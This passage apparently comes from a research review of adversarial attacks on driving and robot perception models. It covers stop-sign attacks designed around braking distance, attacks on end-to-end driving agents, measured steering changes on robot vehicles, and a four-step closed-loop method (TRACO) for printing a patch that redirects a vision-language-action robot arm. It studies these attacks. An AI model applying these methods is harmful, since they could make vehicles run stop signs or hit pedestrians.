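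Stronger attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distances. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under the SIB attack, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was already tracking the sign when the car needed to brake.

#### Designing for the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car's approach. A sign's size in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance. At a steady speed, the number of frames in which the sign is roughly size s is proportional to 1/s², so doubling the size cuts the number of frames to a quarter. Earlier attacks used EOT with every size equally likely. The new ones sampled sizes in proportion to 1/s² and used only distances at which the car could detect the sign and still stop.

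With these changes, the car crossed the stop line in about 72% of runs, up from zero, averaged over six combinations of detector and speed. The rate for individual combinations ranged from 10% to 100%, with ten runs for each. The attacker needed the detector's weights and an estimate of the car's braking distance.

Older attacks sometimes succeeded in the simulator. An adversarial T-shirt pattern made the car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs before the redesign and in 82% afterwards.

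The simulation may also understate the danger because it discards each detection independently. A detector that misses 60% of frames independently has under a 5% chance of missing a given run of six, but that chance rises to 60% if all six frames share the same outcome. Real misses probably cluster, which would make a tracker more likely to drop the sign.

### Altered frames and false lane lines

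Some driving systems have no separate tracker to correct a misread frame. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two "end-to-end" driving agents, whose neural networks turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. The simulated attacks were electromagnetic interference, camera blur caused by sound, and false objects added digitally to the image. The attacker could not query or inspect the agents but could use surrogate models.

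The group scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian (0.5) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 35. In the worst case, an attack lowered the score by 99% without interfering with the car's other sensors. Attacking only some of the frames was enough to cause severe failures. One wrong turn changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up. The tests used a single 1.1-kilometre route.

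Tests on real hardware give a more direct comparison between altering frames and altering the scene. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026) reports attacks on small robot vehicles following a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each attack had ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight under attack. The table gives the average change in steering, in the system's own units. During normal driving, steering varied by 0.018.

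| Attack | What the attacker needed | Change in steering | Loss of frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step perturbation (fast gradient sign method) | Frames and model weights | 0.272 | 21.1% |
| PGD perturbation | Frames and model weights | 0.419 | 68.5% |
| Synthetic road image replaces the camera's | Frames | 0.342 | 0.8% |
| False target replaces the model's output | Access to the model's output | 0.723 | 0.3% |
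| Projected lane lines | A projector by the track | 0.274 | None |

The projected lines, which required no knowledge of the model, changed the steering about as much as the one-step digital attack. PGD had a larger effect but was hard to hide because it increased the processing time by 3,360%, even though it altered only every third frame. At 30 frames a second, the vehicle has 33 milliseconds to process each image. An attacker who computes perturbations on the vehicle's own computer can therefore reveal the attack by slowing that computer down.

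PGD was also poorly tuned in this test. It started from a random change of up to 1 unit per value, and its ten steps of 0.01 could move each value at most 0.1 from there. Much of the perturbation was therefore probably random noise, and a better-tuned version might steer the vehicle further.

Overwriting the model's output changed the steering most on average and took almost no computation, although its effect varied widely between runs. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether any attack made a vehicle leave its lane or hit something, so the steering figures do not show how dangerous the attacks were.

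### A printed patch that redirects a robot arm

An attacker can also use the closed loop when designing a patch. Earlier targeted attacks on robots, such as *TRAP*, optimised a patch on recordings of the robot doing the attacker's task, which no longer match the scene once the patch changes the robot's movements. In October 2026, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, described a method called TRACO that updates the patch as follows:

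1. Run the robot with the current patch and the user's instruction, and record the positions it reaches.
2. Find the point at which the robot stops making progress on the attacker's task.
3. Ask the model, without the patch, what it would do at that point and at earlier ones if it had the attacker's instruction.
4. Change the patch so that the robot acts more like that under the user's instruction, then run it again.

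The same patch is in view throughout, so if the calculation dropped the earlier points, a change to the patch that helps the robot lift an object could spoil the movement that brought the arm to it.

In the physical test, the user told a robot arm to pick up a toy bee, and a printed patch on the wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead. The arm took the watch in 8 of 15 trials with the new patch and in 4 of 15 with a patch from an earlier method. A difference of four trials could easily be chance, but simulations with five models also favoured the new method. In layouts not used to design the attacks, its patches succeeded 50.6% of the time on average, compared with 46.2% for the earlier method. For faint digital changes to the whole image, the figures were 75.9% and 43.2%.

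The attacker in these tests had the model's weights and could run the robot repeatedly while designing the patch. Without that access, the attack was much weaker. When Ye and colleagues tried simulated patches on a variant of the model they had attacked, at most 12% of attempts succeeded. In one simulated test, rephrasing the user's instruction reduced a patch's success rate from 72.8% to 19.6%, so an attacker may also need to know roughly what the user will say.
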